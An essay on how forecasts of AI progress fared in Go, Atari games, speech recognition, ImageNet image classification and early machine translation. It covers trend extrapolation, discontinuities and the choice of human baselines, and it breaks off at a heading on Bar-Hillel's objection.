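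The jump is much larger when measured by Elo ratings. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 99.8 per cent of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 points. Grace's estimates suggest that computation doubled every two years, that each doubling added 100 points, and that these gains made up half of all progress. If so, programs gained about 100 points a year, and AlphaGo's lead was worth about 11 years of progress, just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity. The figure is rough because it depends on about one loss in 500 games and some of the opponents were well below the best.

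The two answers differ because a stone is worth many more rating points near the top, so the size of the jump in Go depends largely on the choice of scale. On Brundage's graph, Lee is at about 3,500 and the smallest version of AlphaGo, which was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, is at about 2,200. The gap between Crazy Stone and Lee was at least 1,300 points but only about 3.5 stones. A forecaster who extrapolated a straight line in stones would have expected a win in 2017, while one who used Elo would have expected it in the late 2020s, closer to Coulom's guess.

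Brundage accepted that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of reported performance but questioned the comparison. The best earlier programs he could find ran on about 36 processors or fewer, mostly without graphics chips. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, and the version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 and 176. The smallest version he discusses used 48 processors and one graphics chip. Additional hardware alone raised the same program's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. The gain averaged roughly 100 points per doubling of graphics chips, although the early doublings added far more than the later ones.

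DeepMind also put unusual effort into AlphaGo, with 15 to 20 people working on it. Individuals, pairs or small university groups wrote most Go programs, and Facebook's had one or two researchers. Other programs were also improving quickly by then. Facebook's darkfmcts3 had gained two or three dan in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks. Brundage suggested that a project like AlphaGo, using the same algorithms on hardware from 10 or 20 years later, might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap.

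Hardware does not account for all of AlphaGo's gain over earlier programs. The version that won 99.8 per cent of its games ran on a single machine with eight graphics chips, and AlphaGo's networks could play about as well as the best earlier programs without searching ahead. Brundage himself thought there was probably some gain on equal hardware, but could not say how much.

Yudkowsky and Brundage are partly answering different questions. The public record of Go strength jumped by some measures, and a forecaster using only that record could have been badly surprised. But the record came from small teams with modest computers, so extrapolating from it meant assuming that nobody would spend much more. Alex Champandard, a specialist in game AI, recalled that experts at a gathering about a year earlier had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.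 A forecast for each level of effort would have made this assumption explicit.

### Brundage's Atari forecasts

Researchers tested learning programs on a collection of about 50 Atari video games. To combine scores from different games, they rescaled each one:

normalised score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human tester − random play)

Atari scores are scaled so that random play scores 0 per cent and a professional game tester scores 100. The same algorithm, with the same settings, learns each game separately. A few enormous scores can dominate the mean across the games, but they have less effect on the median.

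Brundage wrote that programs were near human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, so he forecast how high scores would be at the end of a year instead of when they would reach a human baseline. In May 2016 he predicted that the best median score would be around 190–250 per cent by the end of the year, between the straight line and the exponential curve he had drawn a month earlier. In January 2017 he reported that two new DeepMind results were near the bottom and top of that range.

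Brundage's later review is less favourable to this forecast. He puts the best median score of 2016 at about 150 per cent, or about 250 per cent if researchers could tune the settings separately for each game, so the forecast was right only if tuned results count.

For the end of 2017 he again extended the curves by eye and attached probabilities. He gave an 80 per cent probability that the best median score would be between 300 and 500 per cent, and a 60 per cent probability that it would be between 400 and 500. The mean score was 877 per cent and had exceeded his earlier exponential curve, so he chose a wide interval of 1,500 to 4,000 per cent and gave it a 60 per cent probability.

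A system called Ape-X then reached a median of 434 per cent, and the reported means for other programs exceeded 1,500 per cent. Brundage scored all three forecasts as correct. But Ape-X used far more computing power and playing experience than earlier systems. The best median he found with resources like those of 2016 was Rainbow's 223 per cent. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped him judge the results, thought that none of the three forecasts held at equal computing power.

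| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | With any resources | With resources like those of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 300–500% | 80% | Correct (434%) | Wrong (223%) |
| Median of 400–500% | 60% | Correct (434%) | Wrong (223%) |
| Mean of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Correct | Wrong |
| Average Brier score | | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Counting the three forecasts as wrong would raise his Brier score for the year from 0.22 to 0.31, worse than if he had answered "50 per cent" every time. Question writers can avoid this problem by specifying the resources in advance. For example, one item in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, listed in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, was beating the best Go players after training on only about 50,000 games, as many as those players had played themselves.

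Brundage did worse on an Atari question for which he had no trend to extrapolate. Relying on a few optimistic experts, he estimated a 70 per cent chance that a program would score above 120 per cent on Montezuma's Revenge, but none did so reliably. The game requires long exploration before any reward.

He stated intervals and probabilities for a date one year away, so he could quickly find such errors and see whether he had been too confident. Predicting a single date decades away gives no such feedback. Three overlapping forecasts about similar scores are far too few to establish how well calibrated he was, but a forecaster who repeats the exercise each year can build a record.

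An interval also helps to tell a failed method from ordinary bad luck. Brundage proposed basing error bars on how much past rates of progress had varied and how many data points there were, an approach he took from the researchers Doyne Farmer and François Lafond. In a simple version, yearly gains vary independently around a constant average. If s is their standard deviation over m years, the typical error t years ahead is:

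s × √(t + t² / m)

If 16 years of data showed Go programs gaining an average of one stone a year, with a standard deviation of one stone, a forecast four years ahead would typically be wrong by √5, or 2.2, stones, about two years of progress. Yamashita's error of one year would then be smaller than expected. Coulom's error was eight years, but he gave no range, so we can't tell whether he thought the chance of a win by 2016 was one in five or one in a hundred.

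## Speech recognition error rates

Speech researchers had a single measure that they could apply to any recording. The word error rate compares a system's transcript with a careful human one and counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (added words):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If a system gets one word wrong, misses one and adds one in a 20-word sentence, its error rate is 3 / 20, or 15 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because a transcript can contain more words than the speaker said. *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010) repeats a well-known example in which "recognize speech" comes out as "wreck a nice beach". The speaker said two words, and the transcript has two substitutions and two insertions, so the error rate is 4 / 2, or 200 per cent. Every word counts equally, so omitting "not" raises the error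 rate by the same amount as omitting "the".

### Harder tests every few years

Starting in the late 1980s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave research groups the same recordings and scored their transcripts the same way. A chart of the results, reproduced in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, begins in 1988 and includes a task with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Later tasks used newspaper text with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, then spontaneous speech, broadcasts, and telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection.

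Error rates started high again with each new task. Telephone conversations were harder to recognize than reading aloud because speakers hesitate, start again and use any word they like, whereas people reading aloud speak in complete sentences and the test's designers can limit the words. A forecaster who combined the best scores from successive tests into one record would have seen little progress, even when error rates on each test were falling quickly. Extending the curve for a single test avoided this problem, but the predicted date applied to only one kind of speech.

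The lowest error rate for transcribing broadcast news halved between 1995 and 1998, though the recordings also changed. It was 27 per cent in a 1995 pilot test on a radio business programme. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a best rate of 16.2 per cent for 1997 and 13.5 per cent for 1998. The last year's improvement was slower, equivalent to a halving every 3.8 years. It also depended on long computing times. The best system that took less than ten times the length of the recording had an error rate of 16.1 per cent, almost the same as the best rate for 1997.

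### Extrapolating from hours of speech

The speech researcher Roger Moore extrapolated error rates by amount of training data instead of by time, to estimate how much recorded speech a system would need to match a person (*A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, 2003). He used results from Lamel, Gauvain and Adda, who had trained a broadcast news transcription system on increasing amounts of speech.

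| Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4% |
| 17 | 25.2% |
| 28 | 24.3% |
| 76 | 22.4% |
| 140 | 21.0% |

Each doubling of the data removed about 1.3 percentage points, so the results lay close to a straight line against the logarithm of the hours. The first and last rows give:

points removed by ten times the data = (26.4 − 21.0) / log₁₀(140 / 8) = 4.34

hours needed for zero errors = 140 × 10^(21.0 / 4.34)

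This comes to nearly 10 million hours. Moore's own estimates were 3 to 10 million hours from this experiment and 600,000 to 800,000 from a later one by the same researchers.

He compared these figures with rough estimates that people hear about 10,000 hours of speech by the age of ten and 150,000 by the age of 80. A system would therefore need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. With a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours, it would still have an error rate of 10 to 20 per cent. Moore concluded that researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour of speech, which would change the slope of the line.

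The later experiment's results do not fit one straight line very well. The error rate fell from 53.1 to 33.3 per cent as the training speech grew from 0.2 hours to 1, but only from 20.7 to 18.0 per cent between 33 hours and 123. A line through the last two figures reaches zero at about 790,000 hours, within Moore's range, while a line from 0.2 hours to 123, though a poor fit, reaches it at about 3,300. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which part of the record the forecaster extends.

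Moore's target also made the requirement larger than necessary for his question, since people make mistakes too. He cites a 1997 comparison by Richard Lippmann in which machines made about ten times as many errors as people. If the human error rate on broadcast news was around 2 per cent, the line through the last two figures would reach it at about 300,000 hours.

Recognisers also used a language model, trained on text, to estimate how likely words are to follow one another. One system in the later experiment learned from 135 hours of speech without human transcripts. Its error rate was 37.4 per cent with a language model trained on 1.8 million words, and 23.4 per cent with one trained on more than a billion.

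### The apparent plateau

By 2010 progress on conversational speech seemed to have stopped. Fortner wrote that accuracy had levelled off in 2001 at 80 per cent, an error rate of 20 per cent, and that more data and computing power made no difference. People could reach 98 per cent accuracy. He called the approach of the previous two decades a dead end and saw its failure as a setback for AI in general.

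Moore drew a similar conclusion from the record. Grace reports that in 2012 he thought progress in transcription was slowing and that error rates in conversational speech appeared to be levelling off towards a floor of 20 to 50 per cent.

Part of the plateau was a gap in the data. Fortner dated NIST's last test of conversational speech to 2002 and treated the end of the tests as further evidence that progress had halted. But NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists a test of telephone conversations in autumn 2004. From 2005 to 2009 the series covered meetings, in which several people talk in the same room. NIST's results therefore included no new scores for telephone calls after 2004, and readers could easily mistake the missing scores for a lack of progress. The meeting tests may also explain the upper end of Moore's range.

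### Five surveys of speech researchers

Moore also collected researchers' forecasts. Every six years from 1997, he asked attendees of a speech recognition workshop to give the year in which each statement on a list would come true, or to answer "never". Moore and Marxer report the first four rounds in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2016) and add the fifth in a later paper with the same main title (2023). The table gives the median year for three statements and the median wait across the twelve statements that appeared in every round.

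| Survey | Respondents | Software as accurate as the average transcriber | Automatic transcripts of courts and parliaments | Ten-minute phone chat with an undetected machine | Median wait, 12 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 2020 | 2050 | 13 years |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 2020 | 2050 | 17 years |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 2030 | 2050 | 19 years |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 2030 | 2035 | 10 years |
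| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | 9 years |

Between 1997 and 2009, the date researchers predicted for matching a human transcriber moved 15 years later, so they thought the goal was further away in 2009 than in 1997. The share who answered "never" rose from 9 to 19 per cent over the same period, then fell to 4 per cent in 2015 and zero in 2021, although only 21 people took part in the 2021 round.

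Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In 2003, the dates for this statement ranged from 2005 to 3827, though some answers may have been jokes. Across the statements, answers clustered at round years, especially 2050. The 2009 survey found no correlation between respondents' optimism and how long they had worked in the field. The 1997 participants found their results so negative that they agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies took notice.

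Some forecast dates moved for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The median forecast for when voice booking would become the normal way to reserve a flight went from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, when 41 per cent of respondents said it would never happen. They pointed out that people could book more easily on the web. The outcome depended on what customers would choose, which no trend in error rates could have predicted.

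Survey respondents also predicted when most systems would abandon the hidden Markov model, the standard statistical method for turning sounds into words. In 2009 the median answer was 2033, and 29 per cent said never. Researchers who expected the field to rely on this method for decades had good reason to expect its limits to persist.

### Switchboard after deep neural networks

The change came in 2011, when researchers at Microsoft replaced part of the standard method. They kept the hidden Markov model but used a deep neural network to match short slices of sound to units of speech. With 309 hours of training speech, this cut the error rate on the Switchboard calls in NIST's 2000 test from 23.6 to 16.1 per cent. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 17.1 per cent. Doing slightly better with less than a sixth of the data was the kind of improvement Moore had called for in 2003.

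| Date | System | Error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Microsoft, older method | 23.6% |
| August 2011 | Microsoft, deep neural network | 16.1% |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

When Moore described an asymptote of 20 to 50 per cent in January 2012, the 16.1 per cent result was already below it. His curve came from systems built in one way, so its flattening showed the limit of that design but could not show how a different design would perform. Moore had changed his mind by January 2015, when he described speech recognition in *Beyond Siri* as "effectively a solved problem" and said that the open challenge was to work out why someone had said something.

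A simple extrapolation of the trend from 2011 would have worked well. The error rate halved in the 3¾ years to May 2015. If it had kept halving at that pace, it would have reached 5.9 per cent in early 2017 and 5.1 per cent in late 2017. Microsoft reported those rates in October 2016 and August 2017. A straight line through the 2011 and 2015 results reaches 5.1 per cent in September 2016, nearly a year too early. The forecast is easier to make in hindsight, because two results are weak evidence of a trend and nobody in 2015 knew which human error rate to use as the target.

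*Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Moore's timeline of the field, records that in January 2016 Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, expected speech recognition to reach parity with people "in the next three years". Nine months later, Microsoft claimed to have reached it. Huang had inside knowledge, since he was predicting the results of his own colleagues, who also decided how to measure human performance.

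### The dispute over human parity

Microsoft measured human performance by sending the test calls to the transcription service it already used, mixed in with ordinary work. One person transcribed each call and another listened again to correct the errors. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9 per cent on the Switchboard calls, the same as Microsoft's system. The 2000 test also included CallHome, a set of more informal calls between friends and relatives, on which both the transcribers and the system had error rates of about 11 per cent.

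IBM thought Microsoft's human baseline was too easy to match. In March 2017 it reported results from three transcribers who worked independently, with a fourth person checking their work. IBM used the best of the three as its baseline, with error rates of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard and 6.8 per cent on CallHome. Its system scored 5.5 and 10.3 per cent, so by IBM's standard neither company had reached human parity. In August Microsoft reported 5.1 per cent on Switchboard and claimed parity again.

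| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft measured the error rate of routine professional transcription, while IBM measured that of a good transcriber with extra checking. Moore asked survey respondents about "the average (individual) human transcriber", which is closer to Microsoft's measure. The choice of human baseline changed the date of parity on Switchboard by less than a year. It mattered far more on CallHome, where IBM's system made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers but about 50% more than IBM's best transcriber.

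The Switchboard margins were also tiny. That part of the test has roughly 21,000 words, so the difference between 5.5 and 5.1 per cent is fewer than 100 words. A mistake in handling one call could affect the comparison. AT&T had to submit a corrected run because it had adapted its system wrongly to a single Switchboard conversation (NIST, 2000).

### Scoring the dates and the data requirement

If the Switchboard result counts as matching the average transcriber, the 1997 survey's median forecast of 2020 was three or four years too late. The medians in later surveys were 13 to 19 years too late. But in 2021, four years after the second parity claim, the median answer was still 2030, so most respondents evidently did not think the Switchboard result counted. The survey statement did not specify what kind of speech the software had to transcribe, so nobody can score these forecasts without first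 choosing a test.

Moore's estimate of the data required looks surprisingly accurate when compared with the training data for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. According to UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, the default version was trained on over 75 years of speech (about 660,000 hours) and a larger version on over 500 years (about 4.4 million hours). Each figure falls within one of Moore's two ranges. The larger version outperformed human listeners in a comparison by the linguist Eleanor Chodroff and a colleague.

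The match is mostly a coincidence. Moore's line reached zero errors, but Whisper still makes some. His figures were for broadcast news and the techniques of 2003, while Whisper is a neural network trained on many languages and kinds of recording. The parity systems are a better test of how much speech a machine needs for one well-defined task. Microsoft and IBM trained theirs on about 2,000 hours of transcribed calls, 1/300 of the low end of Moore's range, even though telephone conversations had been harder for machines than news.

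Neither comparison refutes Moore's claim that existing methods would need an impractical amount of data. The forecast was wrong only if read as a claim about speech recognition in general. Whisper's much larger training set probably helped it handle more varied speech, since it has to transcribe recordings unlike those in any one collection.

### What the Switchboard test left out

NIST's 2000 test contains only 40 telephone conversations. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) notes that the Switchboard speakers were native English speakers and argues that recognition worked only "for some people, most of the time". In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial systems from five companies, including Microsoft and IBM, on recorded interviews. The average error rate was 19 per cent for white Americans and 35 per cent for Black Americans, both far above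 the 5 per cent reported in claims of human parity.

Switchboard also recorded each caller on a separate channel, so systems didn't have to deal with overlapping voices. In a meeting, a system has to separate people who talk at once and work out who said what. NIST added that task to its meeting tests in 2007. Respondents to Moore's 2015 survey still named overlapping speech and competing noise among the obstacles to automatic television captions.

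Newer systems have come much closer to human performance in noise, although results vary. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes modern systems as ranging from normal to mildly impaired relative to human listeners. Chodroff found that the larger version of Whisper did better than that, while the default version did not outperform people. She also found that the machines made different kinds of errors from people, a difference that a single error rate does not show.

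Her comparison was in English, and she told UZH News that considerable challenges remain in almost all other languages. NIST's 2000 test also included Mandarin calls, but Microsoft and IBM tested for human parity only on the English ones.

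## Image recognition error rates and ImageNet

Computer vision researchers also measured progress through yearly contests. The PASCAL Visual Object Classes contests (PASCAL VOC) began in 2005 and covered 20 kinds of object, such as cars and aeroplanes. Each contest provided a public set of labelled images and standard scoring software, as Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. In the classification task, a system judged whether a picture contained a given kind of object. In the detection task, it also had to locate the object. The score for both, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a system finds most of the objects with few false alarms.

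### Slow gains before 2012

A forecaster in 2012 would have seen little progress in object detection. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing systems or making minor changes to them. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a notebook of AI results by Eckersley and Nasser, lists best scores on the 2010 detection test of 36.8 from a 2010 paper and 40.4 from a 2013 paper, a gain of 1.2 points a year.

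Classification improved faster. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) reports that a method from 2008 scored 54.5 on the 2007 test and one from 2010 scored 61.7, a gain of 3.6 points a year.

Grace noted that detection progress was slow in 2011 and that some scores fell. She also found that accuracy gains in machine learning were shrinking, except in some vision tasks. This pattern resembled a plateau that the computer scientist Ernest Davis had described in 2012. She published her finding in December 2013, more than a year after the break described below.

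### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010 and used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million images for training. The organisers describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). They published the test images but kept the labels hidden, so teams had to send their guesses to a server for scoring.

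Each photograph had one correct label, even if it showed several objects, and a system could make five guesses:

top-5 error = images whose label is not among the five guesses / all test images

Random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5 per cent, and one team in 2014 had exactly that rate. The table shows the winning results. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, those for 2015 and 2017 from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the one for 2016 from Eckersley and Nasser.

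| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 25% |

The organisers replaced 321 of the test's categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. They considered the results comparable across years because the number of categories and images stayed about the same, but some of the small improvement between 2010 and 2011 could have come from the new categories.

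### How far AlexNet fell below the trend

Only two ImageNet results came before AlexNet in 2012. A straight line through them falls 2.4 percentage points a year and predicts an error rate of 23.4 per cent for 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7 points lower than that, which is about three years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* repeated the calculation for the logarithm of the error rate and for its reciprocal (1 divided by the error rate). Its researchers thought both were more likely than the error rate itself to follow a straight line, since cutting errors from 50 per cent to 49 should be easier than cutting them from 2 per cent to 1. The table adds the dates when the three curves would reach 5.1 per cent, the human error rate that the organisers published in 2014.

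| Curve through 2010 and 2011 | Expected error in 2012 | Size of AlexNet's jump | Date for 5.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 23.4% | 3 years | About 2020 |
| Exponential | 23.6% | 4 years | About 2029 |
| Straight line in 1 / error | 23.8% | 6 years | About 2059 |

None of these jumps reaches the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. But two data points are not enough to tell whether a trend is straight or curved, and AI Impacts calls the trend's shape before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The three curves differ by less than half a percentage point in 2012, but the dates they give for matching the human error rate of 5.1 per cent span almost 40 years. A system passed that rate in 2015, earlier than all three curves predicted.

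Without AlexNet, the best error rate would not have improved in 2012. The runner-up had an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The gap of almost 10 points between AlexNet and the runner-up was far too large to be chance, since Russakovsky and colleagues put the sampling uncertainty for each system at less than half a point.

Earlier winners had trained a classifier on hand-designed features that described things like edges and textures. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which learns for itself which visual patterns matter and can detect them anywhere in the image. As in speech recognition, the trend broke when researchers changed the method.

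AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type of model that Yann LeCun had applied to images in a 1998 publication. In a 2013 email reproduced by Grace, LeCun called AlexNet's method "my good old convolutional net" and credited its success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", or graphics chips. That let the team train a network in about a week on one machine, and they spent eight months trying ways to improve the network. LeCun had an interest in the reputation of convolutional networks, but his account fits the record of a method that needed more data and computing power before it could win.

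Results on smaller tests gave some warning. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, Eckersley and Nasser list a best result of 80.0 per cent correct in July 2011 and 88.8 per cent in June 2012, the second from a group of deep neural networks. The error rate had therefore almost halved by June 2012, four months before AlexNet's result. A forecaster who checked which methods were improving on easier tests could have guessed that the ImageNet trend might break, though not by how much.

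### Progress after the break

The winning error rate fell much faster after AlexNet. It halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2015, whereas at the 2010–2011 pace halving would have taken almost eight years. More people were also working on the problem. The challenge attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014.

A forecaster could have extrapolated this new trend successfully. An exponential curve through the winning results of 2012 and 2014 reaches 5.1 per cent in about March 2015, a month after the first system reached it. A straight line through the same results reaches 5.1 per cent in about December 2014 and zero by early 2016. Russakovsky and colleagues expected in September 2014 that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best systems.

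Convolutional networks also raised scores on PASCAL VOC. At the 2012 workshop, researchers had debated how far the ImageNet results would carry over to detection. The following year, *Rich feature hierarchies* reported a detection score of 53.7 on the 2010 PASCAL VOC test. This beat the previous best in Eckersley and Nasser's list by 13.3 points, a gain that would have taken about 11 years at the earlier rate.

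The break was much smaller in PASCAL VOC classification. The convolutional networks of late 2013 scored 73.4 on the 2007 test, about on the line extended from the 2008 and 2010 scores. *Return of the Devil in the Details* reported 82.4 in 2014, less than two years ahead of that line. These comparisons also rest on very few earlier results, but they suggest that the size of a jump depends heavily on the task.

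### One annotator's score as the human baseline

Untrained people did badly on ImageNet because they had to choose from 1,000 categories and often did not know that the right one existed. The organisers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised, one of whom was Andrej Karpathy, a member of the Stanford team.

Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. His interface listed all the categories with 13 example photographs of each. His error rate was 5.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0 per cent of 258 test images wrong.

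The widely quoted human error rate of about 5 per cent is one person's score, Andrej Karpathy's 5.1 per cent. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent and claimed the first published result to surpass people on the ImageNet challenge. The difference of 0.16 points is two or three images out of 1,500. Chance alone would typically shift Karpathy's score by about 0.6 points, so this comparison could not establish which was better. ResNet's error rate of 3.57 per cent later that year was much more clearly below Karpathy's, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* notes that people sometimes describe it as "super-human".

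AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds a baseline for beginners. Five people tried Karpathy's interface without training and got between 74 and 89 per cent of the images right, with a median of 81. They were not a random sample, and each spent as long on the images as they had patience for. The table shows when systems passed each human baseline.

| Human baseline | Top-5 error | First system below it |
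|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 |
| Less practised annotator | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Either annotator correct | 2.4% | 2017 |

The last row comes from 204 images that both annotators labelled. An image counted as correct if either person got it right, so the pair had up to ten guesses per image. This overstates one person's ability, but specialists in dogs and birds might well have beaten Karpathy's score. A forecast of "human level" performance that didn't specify which human could have been right for any year from 2012 to 2017.

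The two sides also made different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues examined Karpathy's errors and GoogLeNet's and estimated the main causes:

| Cause of error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 37% | 7% |
| Did not think of the category | 24% | |
| Several objects in the picture | 16% | 24% |
| Small or thin object | 0% | 21% |
| Photo filter | 0% | 13% |
| Drawing, toy, statue or similar | 0% | 6% |

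Most of Karpathy's errors came from not knowing the categories well enough. The test included about 120 breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart but a system could learn from a large set of labelled photographs. A system could therefore pass his score with less progress on what he found easy, such as recognising a thin object or a toy.

### Wrong labels and new test sets

Even a perfect system would have a measured error above zero if some labels were wrong. The organisers found about 5 wrong labels among Karpathy's 1,500 images, or 0.3 per cent, which would have had little effect on the winning scores. Later studies found many more problems.

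The most thorough of them, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, a separate set that researchers use to check their systems. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every prominent object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. The study found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 per cent of images that contained nothing from any category.

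A third of the images showed objects from more than one category. Four earlier relabelling studies had put this share between 11.0 and 21.6 per cent. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to first asking annotators to label everything they could find, including objects only a few dozen pixels across. Their annotators were not experts on animal species and could see suggestions from AI models, so some of the new labels may be wrong too.

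Measured error rates on ImageNet can fall below 12 per cent despite these labelling errors. The 2017 winner scored 2.25 per cent on the challenge's test images. With five guesses, a system can often include both the right animal and the similar one named on the label. It can also learn the labellers' habits from the training images. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply that the first guess of EVA-02, a strong system trained on ImageNet, matched the original label on at least a third of the images whose labels annotators had replaced.

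The lowest achievable error rate on ImageNet is unclear, but progress slowed after 2015. If the error had kept halving every 16 months, it would have been about 1.3 per cent in 2017. Wrong labels may explain part of the difference between this figure and the actual error, but the results alone don't show how much was due to labels and how much to slower improvement in the methods. The challenge's classification contest ended after 2017.

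Researchers also collected new photographs to see whether high scores depended on the original ones. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images, by closely following the original collection process. If systems had only adapted to the old test, they should do worse on the new one. Andrei Barbu and colleagues designed ObjectNet (2019), a harder test, to control for biases in earlier image collections.

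Label errors make scores on these sets difficult to interpret as well. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two AI models with different patterns of error gave the same answer. On the original photographs, the shared answer was wrong 4.74 per cent of the time, judged by the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it disagreed with the set's own label 11.15 per cent of the time. They treated the excess as wrong labels:

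(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 images = 436 wrong labels

The same method also counted 436 wrong labels among 18,574 ObjectNet images. Volkov and colleagues present these figures as minimum estimates, but they are minimums only if the models are equally reliable on the old and new photographs. If the new photographs are harder, the models will make more shared mistakes, and the method will count some of those as wrong labels. This is a serious weakness because the new sets were meant to test whether systems do worse on different photographs.

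### Objects that systems still miss

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautioned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. The system had a lower average error rate than Karpathy but missed the correct label for 49 per cent of the test images of letter openers. An average over 1,000 categories can improve quickly while a few categories remain very difficult.

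The 2026 relabelling study found that some of GoogLeNet's weaknesses persisted. Volkov and colleagues tested ten systems and counted only each system's first guess, so the scores are not comparable with top-5 results. All ten did worse on toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects than on single-category images as a whole. The drop was 9.8 points for EffNetV2, a system trained on ImageNet labels, and 2.3 points for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4.

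Overall, GPT-5.4 got 77.6 per cent of the images right under the corrected labels, compared with 91.4 per cent for EVA-02. Its broader training seems to have helped with unusual depictions but not with choosing among ImageNet's categories.

Systems also had trouble with objects removed from their surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each labelled object and showed it alone, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 58.0 per cent. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because the human annotators could recognise many of the smallest objects only from the rest of the picture. But in about 10 per cent of cases, systems failed to recognise the largest object in an image yet correctly identified a smaller one.

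## Machine translation quality and forecasts of human parity

A sentence usually has many good translations, unlike an ImageNet photograph, which has one correct label. Researchers had no widely accepted automatic score for translation until 2002, so early forecasts relied on demonstrations, arguments and small reading tests.

### The 1954 demonstration

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. It translated more than 60 sentences using a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The rules relied on numerical codes attached to dictionary entries. For example, the Russian word "o" can mean "about" or "of", and its code made the program check the code of the word before it. If that word was "nauka" (science), the program chose "of".

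The Georgetown linguists had written the sentences themselves and devised codes that would produce the right English, so a perfect result did not indicate how often the program would succeed on text its designers had not seen.

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that electronic translation in important fields of several languages might be an accomplished fact "five, perhaps three years hence". *Electronic Translation* (1954), in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, adds that he did not think a machine could yet turn a Russian book into an English one. He estimated that scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules. A newspaper report put the vocabulary for 100 rules at 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. Dostert had results from a program of only one size, so he had no evidence of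 how the number of rules would grow with the vocabulary.

### Bar-Hillel's objection

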